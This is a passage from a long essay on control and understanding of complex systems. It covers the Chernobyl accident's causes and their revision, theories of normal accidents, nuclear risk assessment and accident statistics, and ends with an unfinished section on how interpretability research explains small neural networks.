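The operating procedures called for a margin of at least 26 rods at full power. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once. Operators understood this rule as a way to keep enough rods partly inserted to even out the power, which is a real concern in such a large core.

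The margin also affected safety in two ways that the procedures did not mention. A low margin made the void coefficient more positive, as the design institute had noted in a 1980 study. It also meant that more rods were at the top, where a scram would begin by pushing water out of the lower core. Calculations after the accident gave these results:

| Margin when the scram begins | Effect of the scram on reactivity |
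|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase during the first eight seconds |

In most reactors, pulling the control rods further out leaves more neutron absorption for a scram to add. An operator with ordinary training would therefore have had no reason to suspect that withdrawing the rods made an RBMK's emergency protection worse.

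The operators also had trouble finding out what the margin was. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from some 4,000 inputs, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG, or about five according to Nuclear Engineering International. No alarm sounded when the margin became too low, and the automatic protection system did not respond to it.

### 25 and 26 April 1986

The crew were shutting Unit 4 down for maintenance and planned a test during the shutdown. If a large pipe broke and the plant lost outside power, the emergency cooling was supposed to draw electricity from a turbine that was still spinning, until the diesel generators took over. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without anyone testing this. In trials at the plant, the electricity supply had not stayed steady for long enough, and engineers now wanted to try improved equipment.

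| Time | Event | Margin, in rods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to lower the power from 3,200 MW of heat | 31 |
| 07:10 | The reactor is at about half power | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | The crew disconnect the emergency cooling for the test. The grid controller in Kiev asks them to keep generating | |
| 23:10 | The power reduction resumes | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:05 | Power is at 720 MW | |
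| 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW | |
| About 01:00 | Power steadies at 200 MW | |
| 01:03 and 01:07 | Operators start the seventh and eighth coolant pumps | |
| 01:22:30 | The computer stores data from which others later calculate the margin | 6–8 |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight pumps start to slow down | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the scram button | |
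| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that power is too high and rising too fast | |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates a ruptured fuel channel | |

The computer calculated a margin of 13.2 rods on the first morning, below the shutdown limit of 15. It had left out 12 automatic rods, so the true margin may have been above the limit. The commission still counted the next six hours of operation as a violation. Xenon had built up after the first power reduction, but it then decayed, and the margin had recovered to 26 rods by the end of the nine-hour delay.

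Power fell to 30 MW while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another. At such low power, xenon accumulated again, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to raise the power to 200 MW and hold it there. The extra pumps increased the flow of water, which left less steam in the core and lowered reactivity, so the operators withdrew still more rods.

The operators also had poor instruments. The reactor was running at 200 MW, about 6% of full power, and below 10% control relied solely on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height. These detectors could not show that the power had two peaks, one near the top of the core and one near the bottom, with a band of xenon between them. Under such conditions an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

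With the core in this condition, a scram could make the lower half supercritical almost on its own. Calculations show that the power shifted into the bottom two metres. The water there was close to boiling, so the extra heat soon produced steam, which added reactivity. The fuel broke up and burst its channels. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two broken channels, but steam from three or four was enough to lift the 2,000-tonne cover, and the rising cover tore the remaining channels apart. The control rods jammed about halfway down.

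An overview in Nuclear Engineering International gives estimates of peak power between 140 and 400 times the normal maximum. One worker died immediately and another within hours. By the magazine's count, 28 people then died of acute radiation sickness and one of a coronary thrombosis.

### The account given in Vienna and its revision

In August 1986 the Soviet delegation attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". INSAG found the explanation plausible and gave it prominence. Six years later it had to withdraw or qualify much of what it had said about the crew:

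| Criticism in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 MW, which was forbidden | No such rule existed |
| An operator's error caused the fall to 30 MW | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been faulty |
| The crew disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had the authority to approve this and did. It did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a scram that would have saved the reactor when the turbine stopped | Procedures required them to block it at low power. It might have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier |
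| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | It was still working, at a lower setting |
| They ran all eight pumps at excessive flow | Running eight was allowed, but the flow through some pumps was above the limit |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | True, and more important than INSAG had realised |

The Soviet delegation had not mentioned the positive scram. Outside analysts discovered it when they could not reproduce the power surge in their models from steam alone, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it publicly in 1987. But Volkov had named the control rods and the void coefficient as the cause in a letter to his institute's director on 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, and had written to the country's leaders on 9 May. A group at the power ministry reached similar conclusions by the end of May. In June a council chaired by the same director,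 A. P. Aleksandrov, reduced the causes to staff errors. The officials who prepared the Vienna account therefore had a better explanation available.

INSAG still criticised the crew. When they could not reach the planned test power of about 700 MW, they changed the test on the spot, although the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. They had left the emergency cooling disconnected for about eleven hours. They had also withdrawn so many rods that a scram would have been slow to take effect even with a sound rod design. INSAG called the unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible of these actions.

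INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its first report, for the attitudes and practices that should make safety a priority at a nuclear plant. By 1992 it was criticizing the safety culture of the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. The term is so broad that it explains little unless someone says who should have done what, but INSAG-7 gives specific examples. The design institute found a dangerous fault and did not correct it, and the regulator approved a reactor that broke the country's own rules. One of those rules required designers to prove a reactor safe if its power coefficient could become positive, and the RBMK's designers had not done so.

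### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov had written the test programme and was in the control room that night. He received a radiation dose of about 600 rem and spent almost four years in prison. He had an obvious interest in clearing himself, but some of his objections are technical and can be checked.

Dyatlov says that the 700 MW in the test programme was his own figure and had nothing to do with safety. He had expected to check the main safety valves at the same time, which needed a lot of steam. After the power dropped, he settled for 200 MW because it was enough for the test. INSAG says instead that the crew could not reach 700 MW. Dyatlov replies that raising the power of a reactor with a positive power coefficient is easy, but he does not account for the xenon, which the operators were already withdrawing rods to overcome.

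Dyatlov is more convincing about the coolant. INSAG thought the water was so close to boiling when it entered the core that steam formed near the bottom. Dyatlov points out that a stronger flow raises the pressure at the inlet, and therefore the boiling point, and calculates that boiling began near the top. The Shteynberg commission also places the steam in the upper part of the core.

His main argument concerns the reactivity margin. The operators let it fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8. By a published estimate, a change of 25 rods alters the void effect by 0.5 percentage points of reactivity, so the seven missing rods added

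7/25 × 0.5 = 0.14 points

to an effect that was already 2.5 to 3 points. The violation therefore increased the void effect by only about 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that the crew made the void coefficient dangerous. It does not answer the charge about the scram, which depended much more strongly on the margin. Dyatlov's reply to that is that a properly designed scram works from any rod position, and that nobody could have expected operators to compensate for a fault they did not know about.

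The commission also supports him by describing how an RBMK could have reached a similar state without anyone breaking a rule. A fault in the power grid could have triggered an automatic reduction from full power to 200 or 300 MW, with the margin at the permitted 26 rods. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and the shutdown that the rules then required could have caused the same accident.

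### What set off the surge

The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the scram button. Dyatlov says the atmosphere was calm and the crew wanted to shut the reactor down only because the test was over. In his view, the scram caused the explosion. INSAG, more cautiously, thinks the slowing pumps probably let some extra steam form first, and that the rods then added the decisive reactivity.

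The records support Dyatlov's account of the order of events. Coolant flow fell by only 10–15% in the 36 seconds before the scram, and the commission found no rise in power in that time and nothing that required the crew to act. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 proposed explanations, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and failing pumps, with the recorded data. Only the effect of the displacers did not contradict the data.

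But calculations have not settled the matter. The Abagyan group describes three computer models of what the rods did. All three show power rising after the button was pressed, by factors from 3.5 to about 80, but none reproduces the alarms that came three seconds later. (Dyatlov notes that the recorder worked in whole seconds, so the gap could have been almost four seconds.) The chief design institute, which had designed the rods and so had an interest in clearing them, concluded in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, perhaps failing pumps, must have contributed.

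The results are also sensitive to the starting conditions. In another calculation, varying the initial distribution of power by up to 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached a destructive temperature from 5 to 40. Nobody knows the distribution that accurately, because the instruments did not record it in enough detail and the main recording program had stopped three times in the last hour. INSAG asks whether the exact trigger matters, since either a pump failure or a scram could have destroyed a reactor in that state. The exact trigger mattered little for improving the other RBMKs, because engineers had to correct both weaknesses anyway.

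### Changes to the other RBMKs

The Soviet authorities announced the main technical changes less than a month and a half after the accident. According to INSAG-7 and the two Soviet reports it contains, by 1992 engineers had

- put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and begun changing to more highly enriched fuel, which brought the effect of losing all the coolant down to about +β
- replaced the control rods with a version that leaves no column of water at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds
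- added 24 fast rods that remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds
- raised the normal reactivity margin to 43–48 rods and the shutdown limit to 30, with a display in the control room
- set a minimum of 700 MW for steady operation.

Several of these ideas were old. After an accident at Leningrad Unit 1 in 1975, a ministry commission had asked for a faster shutdown system and, according to Dyatlov, also recommended a lower void coefficient and redesigned rods. The ministry officially blamed that accident on a manufacturing defect, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned the real causes.

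### Control or understanding?

The dangerous effects at Chernobyl were documented before the accident, and the reactor's designers knew that both steam and a scram could add reactivity. But they had not calculated how large the two effects would be together at low power in a core full of xenon, the conditions that the crew created. The Shteynberg commission concluded that the designers knew about the defects but did not understand that these could lead to a disaster. Chernobyl is therefore not a clear example of losing control of a well-understood machine, because the designers understood the components well but not how the whole system would behave in those conditions.

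The crew did not know what the designers knew about the scram. They were also wrong about the reason for the rule on the margin, and did not know the margin's value. In Woodward's sense, they did not understand the reactor, because they could not have said what pressing the scram button would do.

There was also a real loss of control, which may have begun almost an hour before the explosion. The commission suspected that from about 00:30 no scram could have ended the reaction without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. Somebody with complete knowledge might still have found a way to shut the reactor down safely. The 24 short rods that enter from below had no displacer problem at the bottom of the core, and in 1977 the designers had proposed inserting them during a scram. Nobody has shown that this would have worked that night. Even so, the difficulty came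 from a design that its owners could have corrected years earlier with methods they already had.

I would therefore count Chernobyl mainly as a failure of understanding.

The designers had not completed the analysis, and the operators had not been told what the designers did know. A rule can protect people who do not know the reason for it, and the crew did break the 15-rod limit. But the operators had no gauge for that limit, and even a reactor kept within the limit had only a weak scram in the first six seconds.

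## Interacting failures, risk calculations and the accident record

The RBMK's designers knew that steam and a scram could each add reactivity, but they had not calculated the two effects together. Sociologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether people can foresee such combinations in a plant with thousands of parts. Engineers also calculate how often serious accidents should happen, and reactors have now run long enough to compare those calculations with experience.

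### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, classifies systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. This is likely when one component serves several purposes, when unrelated equipment shares a room, or when operators have to infer the system's condition from indirect readings. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and a disturbance in one part soon reaches the others.

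Perrow placed nuclear plants high on the scales of both complexity and coupling. A dam is also tightly coupled, but it is fairly simple. The parts of a university are loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture does not disrupt the library, even though the university as a whole is complex.

The argument starts with the small failures that happen all the time in any large plant. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three, so nobody can examine every combination in advance. In a complex system, some failures will interact in ways that operators misread. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can correct their mistake. Extra safety devices help against known failures, but they also add parts that can interact. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he expected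 them to be rare.

He also thought no way of organising the staff would solve the problem. People who face an unexpected interaction need freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled process needs everyone to carry out prescribed steps immediately, which calls for central control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the dilemma as an organisation being unable to be both centralised and decentralised. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

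### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, electricity grids and nuclear plants to learn how some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists the habits they found. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" report their own mistakes and study near misses, and they treat a long period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of anything odd. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone may stop the work.

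These findings suggest a way out of Perrow's dilemma. An organisation can centralise its goals and priorities by training everyone in them, while decentralising decisions to the people on the spot.

But a good record may be partly luck. A plant with a yearly accident risk of one in 1,000, ten times the American regulator's goal, would still have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident. Researchers who choose organisations for their good records will therefore include some that have just been lucky. Organisations also change. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts work on ordinary days, and are then unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination.

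### Is the theory testable?

Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so two people can classify the same plant differently. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this objection in 1999. The theory also gives no accident rate, so even decades without an accident would not refute it.

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy discuss, object that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait is longer than the system's life. They are right about a single reactor. If the risk of an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a reactor that runs for 60 years has a 0.6% chance of having one. For some 400 reactors, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 90%. A government deciding whether to allow nuclear power at all has to consider the larger risk.

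The major reactor accidents do not fit Perrow's theory especially well. The operators at Three Mile Island faced an interaction they could not understand in time, but an engineer at the reactor's supplier had predicted it in a memo. At Fukushima the main failure was simple, since one wave flooded most of the power supply. The theory describes how these accidents felt in the control room better than it explains why nobody had prevented them.

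### Leveson's view

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that interactions cause accidents but denies that such accidents are unavoidable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats safety as a control problem. In her account, a system is safe if its designers, managers and regulators enforce constraints on its behaviour, and accidents happen when a constraint is missing or not enforced.

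One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt probably caused their sensors to signal briefly that it had landed. The software was designed to stop the engines on landing, so it stopped them about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, the sensors and the software each met their specifications, but the designers had left out a requirement that the software discard signals from before the final approach.

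On this view, making every part more reliable does not make the whole system safe. Chernobyl's control rods moved as their makers intended, but they pushed water out of the lower core as they entered, which added reactivity. The system lacked a constraint that a scram must never add reactivity.

To find such gaps with Leveson's method, analysts list the losses to avoid and map who or what controls each process, up to managers and regulators. They then ask what would happen if each command were missing, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon. This gives engineers a procedure to follow, which Perrow's theory mostly does not. It also makes the problem of 166 million combinations smaller, because analysts work back from a few dangerous outcomes instead of forward from every part. But they still have to recognise which commands are dangerous, and the method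 gives no probability. Leveson's theory is not easy to refute either, because after an accident one can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented it.

### Event trees and fault trees

Regulators also want to know how likely an accident is. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor the commission had recruited to estimate this risk. Rasmussen had to deal with thousands of safety components per reactor, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). According to an NRC history, he and the commission's Saul Levine spent three years and $3 million on the project. The accident had never happened, so they had to estimate its likelihood from the failure rates of parts.

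Their method became known as probabilistic risk assessment, and engineers still use its two main tools. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. EDF Energy's assessment of the EPR, a French-designed reactor, uses fault trees to find how likely each system is to fail and event trees to turn these figures into a core damage frequency.

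Suppose that a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water once in ten years. Two emergency pumps can take over, and either one is enough. Each fails once in 100 demands, because its motor does not start, a valve is shut or it has no power. If both pumps fail, operators can try another way of cooling the core, which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this route is

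0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year

or once in a million years. An analyst repeats this for every initiating event and every branch, and adds up the results.

### Failures with a shared cause

Two pumps in the same plant are rarely independent. They may come from the same factory, draw water from the same tank and depend on the same technician. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once. Then the chance that both fail is

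shared causes: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate causes: 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008

total: about 0.00108

The pumps now fail together about once in 900 demands, compared with once in 10,000 in the simple calculation. This makes core damage by this route about eleven times as likely, or about once every 93,000 years.

Adding a third pump of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared causes disable it too, all three fail about once in 1,000 demands. Designers gain more from a different kind of pump in another room with its own power supply, because fewer causes can disable both kinds.

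Early estimates left out interactions between failures. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, on the grounds that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. Raju also does a calculation for Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami left only one of 13 emergency generators supplying power. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about one in a hundred billion.

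Rasmussen's team knew about the problem, and the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on such "common mode" failures. But it is hard to find out how common they are. In the example, both pumps fail once in about 5,000 demands if 1% of failures are shared, and once in about 480 if 20% are. Shared failures of reliable equipment are rare, so analysts often have little data for choosing between such percentages.

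Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, identify another kind of dependence, between initiating events and the availability of protection. Core damage frequency is the rate of initiating events multiplied by the fraction of them that occur while protection is unavailable. Analysts usually replace that fraction with the share of all time during which protection is unavailable. This substitution is correct only if initiating events are no more frequent at those times than at others.

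For example, suppose that initiating events occur once in ten years and protection is unavailable 0.1% of the time. The usual calculation gives a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. But technicians repairing a safety system may also disturb the rest of the plant. If initiating events are ten times as frequent during repairs, the true figure is about one in 1,000 years. The usual calculation leaves out the covariance between the frequency of initiating events and the unavailability of protection, meaning how far they rise and fall together. Wortman and colleagues argue that plant records contain far too little data to estimate this covariance.

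Some critics conclude that published risk figures are too optimistic and that regulators should stop using them. Their mathematics is sound, but the covariance could also be negative. A plant that schedules repairs for quiet periods or reactor shutdowns would be safer than the usual calculation suggests. A biased figure can still help an engineer decide which of two pumps to replace first, provided the bias affects both about equally.

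### How people received the Reactor Safety Study

The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the hundred reactors it projected for the United States by about 1980. According to the NRC's history, the executive summary presented such low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified, and some officials had wanted the method to prove reactors safe.

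After strong criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the commission announced that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method in regulatory decisions (NRC, 1979). The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, thought the critics had the direction of the error wrong. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overestimated the risk and at worst underestimated it by a factor of less than four.

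Three Mile Island melted down two months after the commission's statement. The accident began with a small leak, as one would expect from the study's ranking of risks. The ranking was therefore useful, even though nobody could vouch for the study's estimate of the total risk. Risk assessments of individual plants became common after the accident.

### Counting core-damage accidents

The IAEA (2025) puts the industry's experience at about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. Adding two years for each of the 415 reactors that GRS lists as currently operating brings the total to about 21,000 by the end of 2026.

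The number of accidents is harder to establish, because the IAEA publishes no complete list. All analysts include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and most exclude military and experimental reactors. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) adds an accident near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967. Raju omits it but includes partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

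Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju counts it as three because each reactor contributes its own years of operation to the total. Raju's count is more useful for estimating the risk to a particular reactor, and Rose and Sweeting's for estimating how often such an accident will happen somewhere in the world.

The NRC's goal is a calculated core damage frequency below one in 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, 21,000 reactor-years would produce 2.1 accidents on average. The last column below gives the chance of at least as many accidents as were counted if the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years.

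| Accidents counted | Number | One per this many reactor-years | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 7,000 | 35% |
| The same plus Dumfries | 4 | 5,300 | 16% |
| The first three plus Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 6 | 3,500 | 2% |
| All of the above | 7 | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| As in the third row, but each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 2,600 | Not calculated |

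The calculation assumes independent accidents, so it does not apply to the last row.

The three famous accidents alone are compatible with the goal, but it looks too optimistic for the world's reactors once the smaller meltdowns are included. Some of these could reasonably be left out, because risk assessments normally use "core damage" to mean severe damage to a large part of the core, and the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted about 50 kg of fuel. The goal is also American, and the RBMK would never have passed an American licensing review. By Rose and Sweeting's figures, American power reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one core melt. At a rate of one melt per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 31%, so the American record does not settle the question either.

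In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, mentions only three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years. It adds that about ten other cores have melted, mostly in military or experimental reactors.

### What statisticians make of so few events

Rose and Sweeting count four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, a rate of one in 3,700. Their 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, which includes the regulator's goal. For a world with 443 reactors, they expect between 0.8 and 7.7 core melts in 25 years. The absence of core melts since Fukushima does little to narrow this range, because a rate of one in 3,700 would still give about a 19% chance of none in the roughly 6,200 reactor-years since 2011.

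Rose and Sweeting (2016) say in *How safe is nuclear power?* that their results support Perrow's claim that reactors cannot run without major accidents. But a count of accidents cannot show whether people could have prevented them, and only unavoidable accidents would support his claim.

Raju uses a different comparison to reach a stronger conclusion, that the method of risk assessment is seriously flawed. The makers of the EPR and the AP1000, an American design, calculate core damage frequencies of about one in 1.4 million and one in 2 million reactor-years. Raju starts with no preference between possible accident rates and updates on the eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. This gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is as low as the one calculated for the EPR. Allowing for safety to improve exponentially over time raises the probability only to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

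The result depends on treating new designs as part of the same population as the old ones, but neither the EPR nor the AP1000 had yet run when Raju's data ended in 2012. Raju's second calculation also assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. This excludes much of the industry's claim in advance, since the World Nuclear Association cites a calculated 1,600-fold fall in the frequency of large releases between the earliest reactors and those now being built. Assessments of older plants were less favourable. Rose and Sweeting cite American and German studies with results from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900, a range that includes most of the observed rates in the table.

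Raju is still right to be sceptical of the makers' numbers. Confirming a rate of one accident in 1.4 million reactor-years with 95% confidence would take about 4 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 10,000 years with 400 reactors of that type. Such a figure therefore depends entirely on the model, including whatever its makers assumed about shared causes of failure and floods.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports a reply from specialists in risk assessment. They say that most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so nobody should expect the results to match the total accident rate. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help a regulator or a member of the public who has taken the published number to be the whole risk.

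Some experts doubt that the accident record can be used to judge today's reactors, because the industry changes its plants after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable patterns among clients who learn from their mistakes. To get more data, they collected 174 events, including minor ones and some at mines and fuel factories, and measured them by cost in 2013 dollars. The rate of events costing over $20 million began to fall in the 1970s, dropped further after Chernobyl and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year.

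The median cost of events above $20 million also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest events became more extreme. In the later period, an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times as rare, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control may suppress small accidents while leaving the largest ones possible. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, with "tremendous" uncertainty. A later analysis of 216 events, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, lengthened this period to between 60 and 150 years.

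These trends depend on which accidents the lists include. Wheatley and colleagues searched English-language sources and extended an earlier list by Sovacool. Rose and Sweeting found that Sovacool's list contained 54 American accidents, when the rate in other countries would imply about 15. Either American plants had far more accidents or American journalists and regulators recorded more of them. Using Sovacool's list, they found that the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. In a shorter list from the *Guardian*, the rate showed no obvious improvement after the first 500 reactor-years.

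### Everyday operation

Routine operation provides far more data than accidents do. The average American reactor had several unplanned scrams a year in the early 1980s and has had fewer than one a year since about 2000. The decline matters for safety as well as output, because each unplanned scram is an initiating event after which the cooling systems must work.

Reactors also spend more time producing electricity. The capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) gives a world average of 83.7% for 2025. The average has risen in every decade since the 1970s, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and reactors over 40 years old do as well as younger ones. Planned refuelling accounts for part of the shortfall. People control most reactors very well by the ordinary standard of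 keeping a machine in the condition its operators want.

However, a plant with good operating figures can still have a serious hidden fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the water. The plant had been running normally, and the NRC had let it run for some weeks past the agency's preferred date for inspecting the lid, partly because of a risk calculation. A high capacity factor shows that a plant is available, and an owner can raise the figure for a while by postponing inspections.

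### What control has cost

Safety equipment, inspections, staff training and delays during regulatory design reviews all cost money. New reactors in the West have become very expensive. Two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget of about $14 billion. It is difficult to say how much safety added to the cost, because unfinished designs, inexperienced builders and interest on loans also raised it.

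Regulation may also have recovered part of its cost by making plants run better. A *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's history of nuclear regulation, questions whether regulation can be both "nuclear power's albatross and its savior". The reviewer doubts that rules based on risk calculations caused most of the improvement, since operators also gained experience and the technology matured. These changes happened together, so the operating figures don't show how much each contributed.

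Accidents are a cost of imperfect control. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, Wheatley and colleagues' model gives an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. Spread over the 2,702 terawatt-hours that reactors generated in 2025, that is about 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of electricity. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much as Fukushima, the figure is about 0.2 cents. With no upper limit on the cost of an accident, the model gives an infinite average, because the rarest accidents dominate it. Losses are small in most years, but taxpayers usually bear most of the loss from a very large accident, so plant owners have less reason to pay for protection than these totals suggest.

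## How far understanding an AI model helps to control it

The crew of Fukushima's Unit 1 lacked instrument readings, whereas the developers of an AI model can read every number inside it but still cannot explain most of what it does.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by fixed values called weights, adds up the results and applies simple rules, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer scores every possible next token. The program picks one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

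GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 6 billion weights in 28 layers. Anyone who has the weights can repeat its calculations, stop at any layer and copy out the numbers it produces, called activations. Component understanding and state knowledge are therefore complete, but system understanding is poor because nobody can say what most of the weights do together. A neuron, which is one position in a layer's activations, often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that models represent each concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and that these patterns overlap, which lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons.

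Developers do not need to untangle this to shape a model's behaviour. They choose a measure of error, L, such as how badly the model predicts the next token in a training text. A computer then works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight w and adjusts them all:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The step size η is small, and the computer repeats the adjustment many thousands of times. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and often reward it for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Nobody has to know what a particular weight is for, so this is control without understanding, like a thermostat's. But developers can check the model's behaviour only on the inputs they try. Interpretability researchers hope that an explanation of its internal workings would also show how it behaves on other inputs.

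### A small network explained in full

The best-known complete explanation of a neural network is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 60 and 70 make 17. It has one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

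The network adds by turning. On a dial with 113 marks, a pointer that moves 60 marks and then another 70 stops at 17. The network uses five such dials at once. On each dial, one unit moves the pointer by k marks, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network stores the pointer's position as a sine and a cosine and combines two turns with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each possible answer c then gets a score made up of five terms of the form

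cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5, because every term is 1. One dial alone would not separate the answers well. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the dial with k = 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 marks is almost a full turn. On all five dials together it scores only 1.4.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the measure of error on unseen pairs, already tiny, fell to about a fifth of its previous value. Deleting the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues could also track the five frequencies forming during training, well before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. That rise was sudden and came as the network lost what it had memorised.

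They could therefore say what would happen if they changed the network's parts, which is understanding in Woodward's sense. But the explanation did not easily apply to other networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues showing that a network can learn to do the same sum by a different method, or by several methods in parallel.

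Multiplication took longer to explain. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method only looked complicated because of how it was analyzed. A one-layer network trained to multiply modulo 113, where only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts, uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. For example, when dividing by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the network again uses only a few frequencies. Researchers needed the right mathematical description before they could see the simple method, even in a tiny network doing a task they understood perfectly.

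### Locating a fact and changing it

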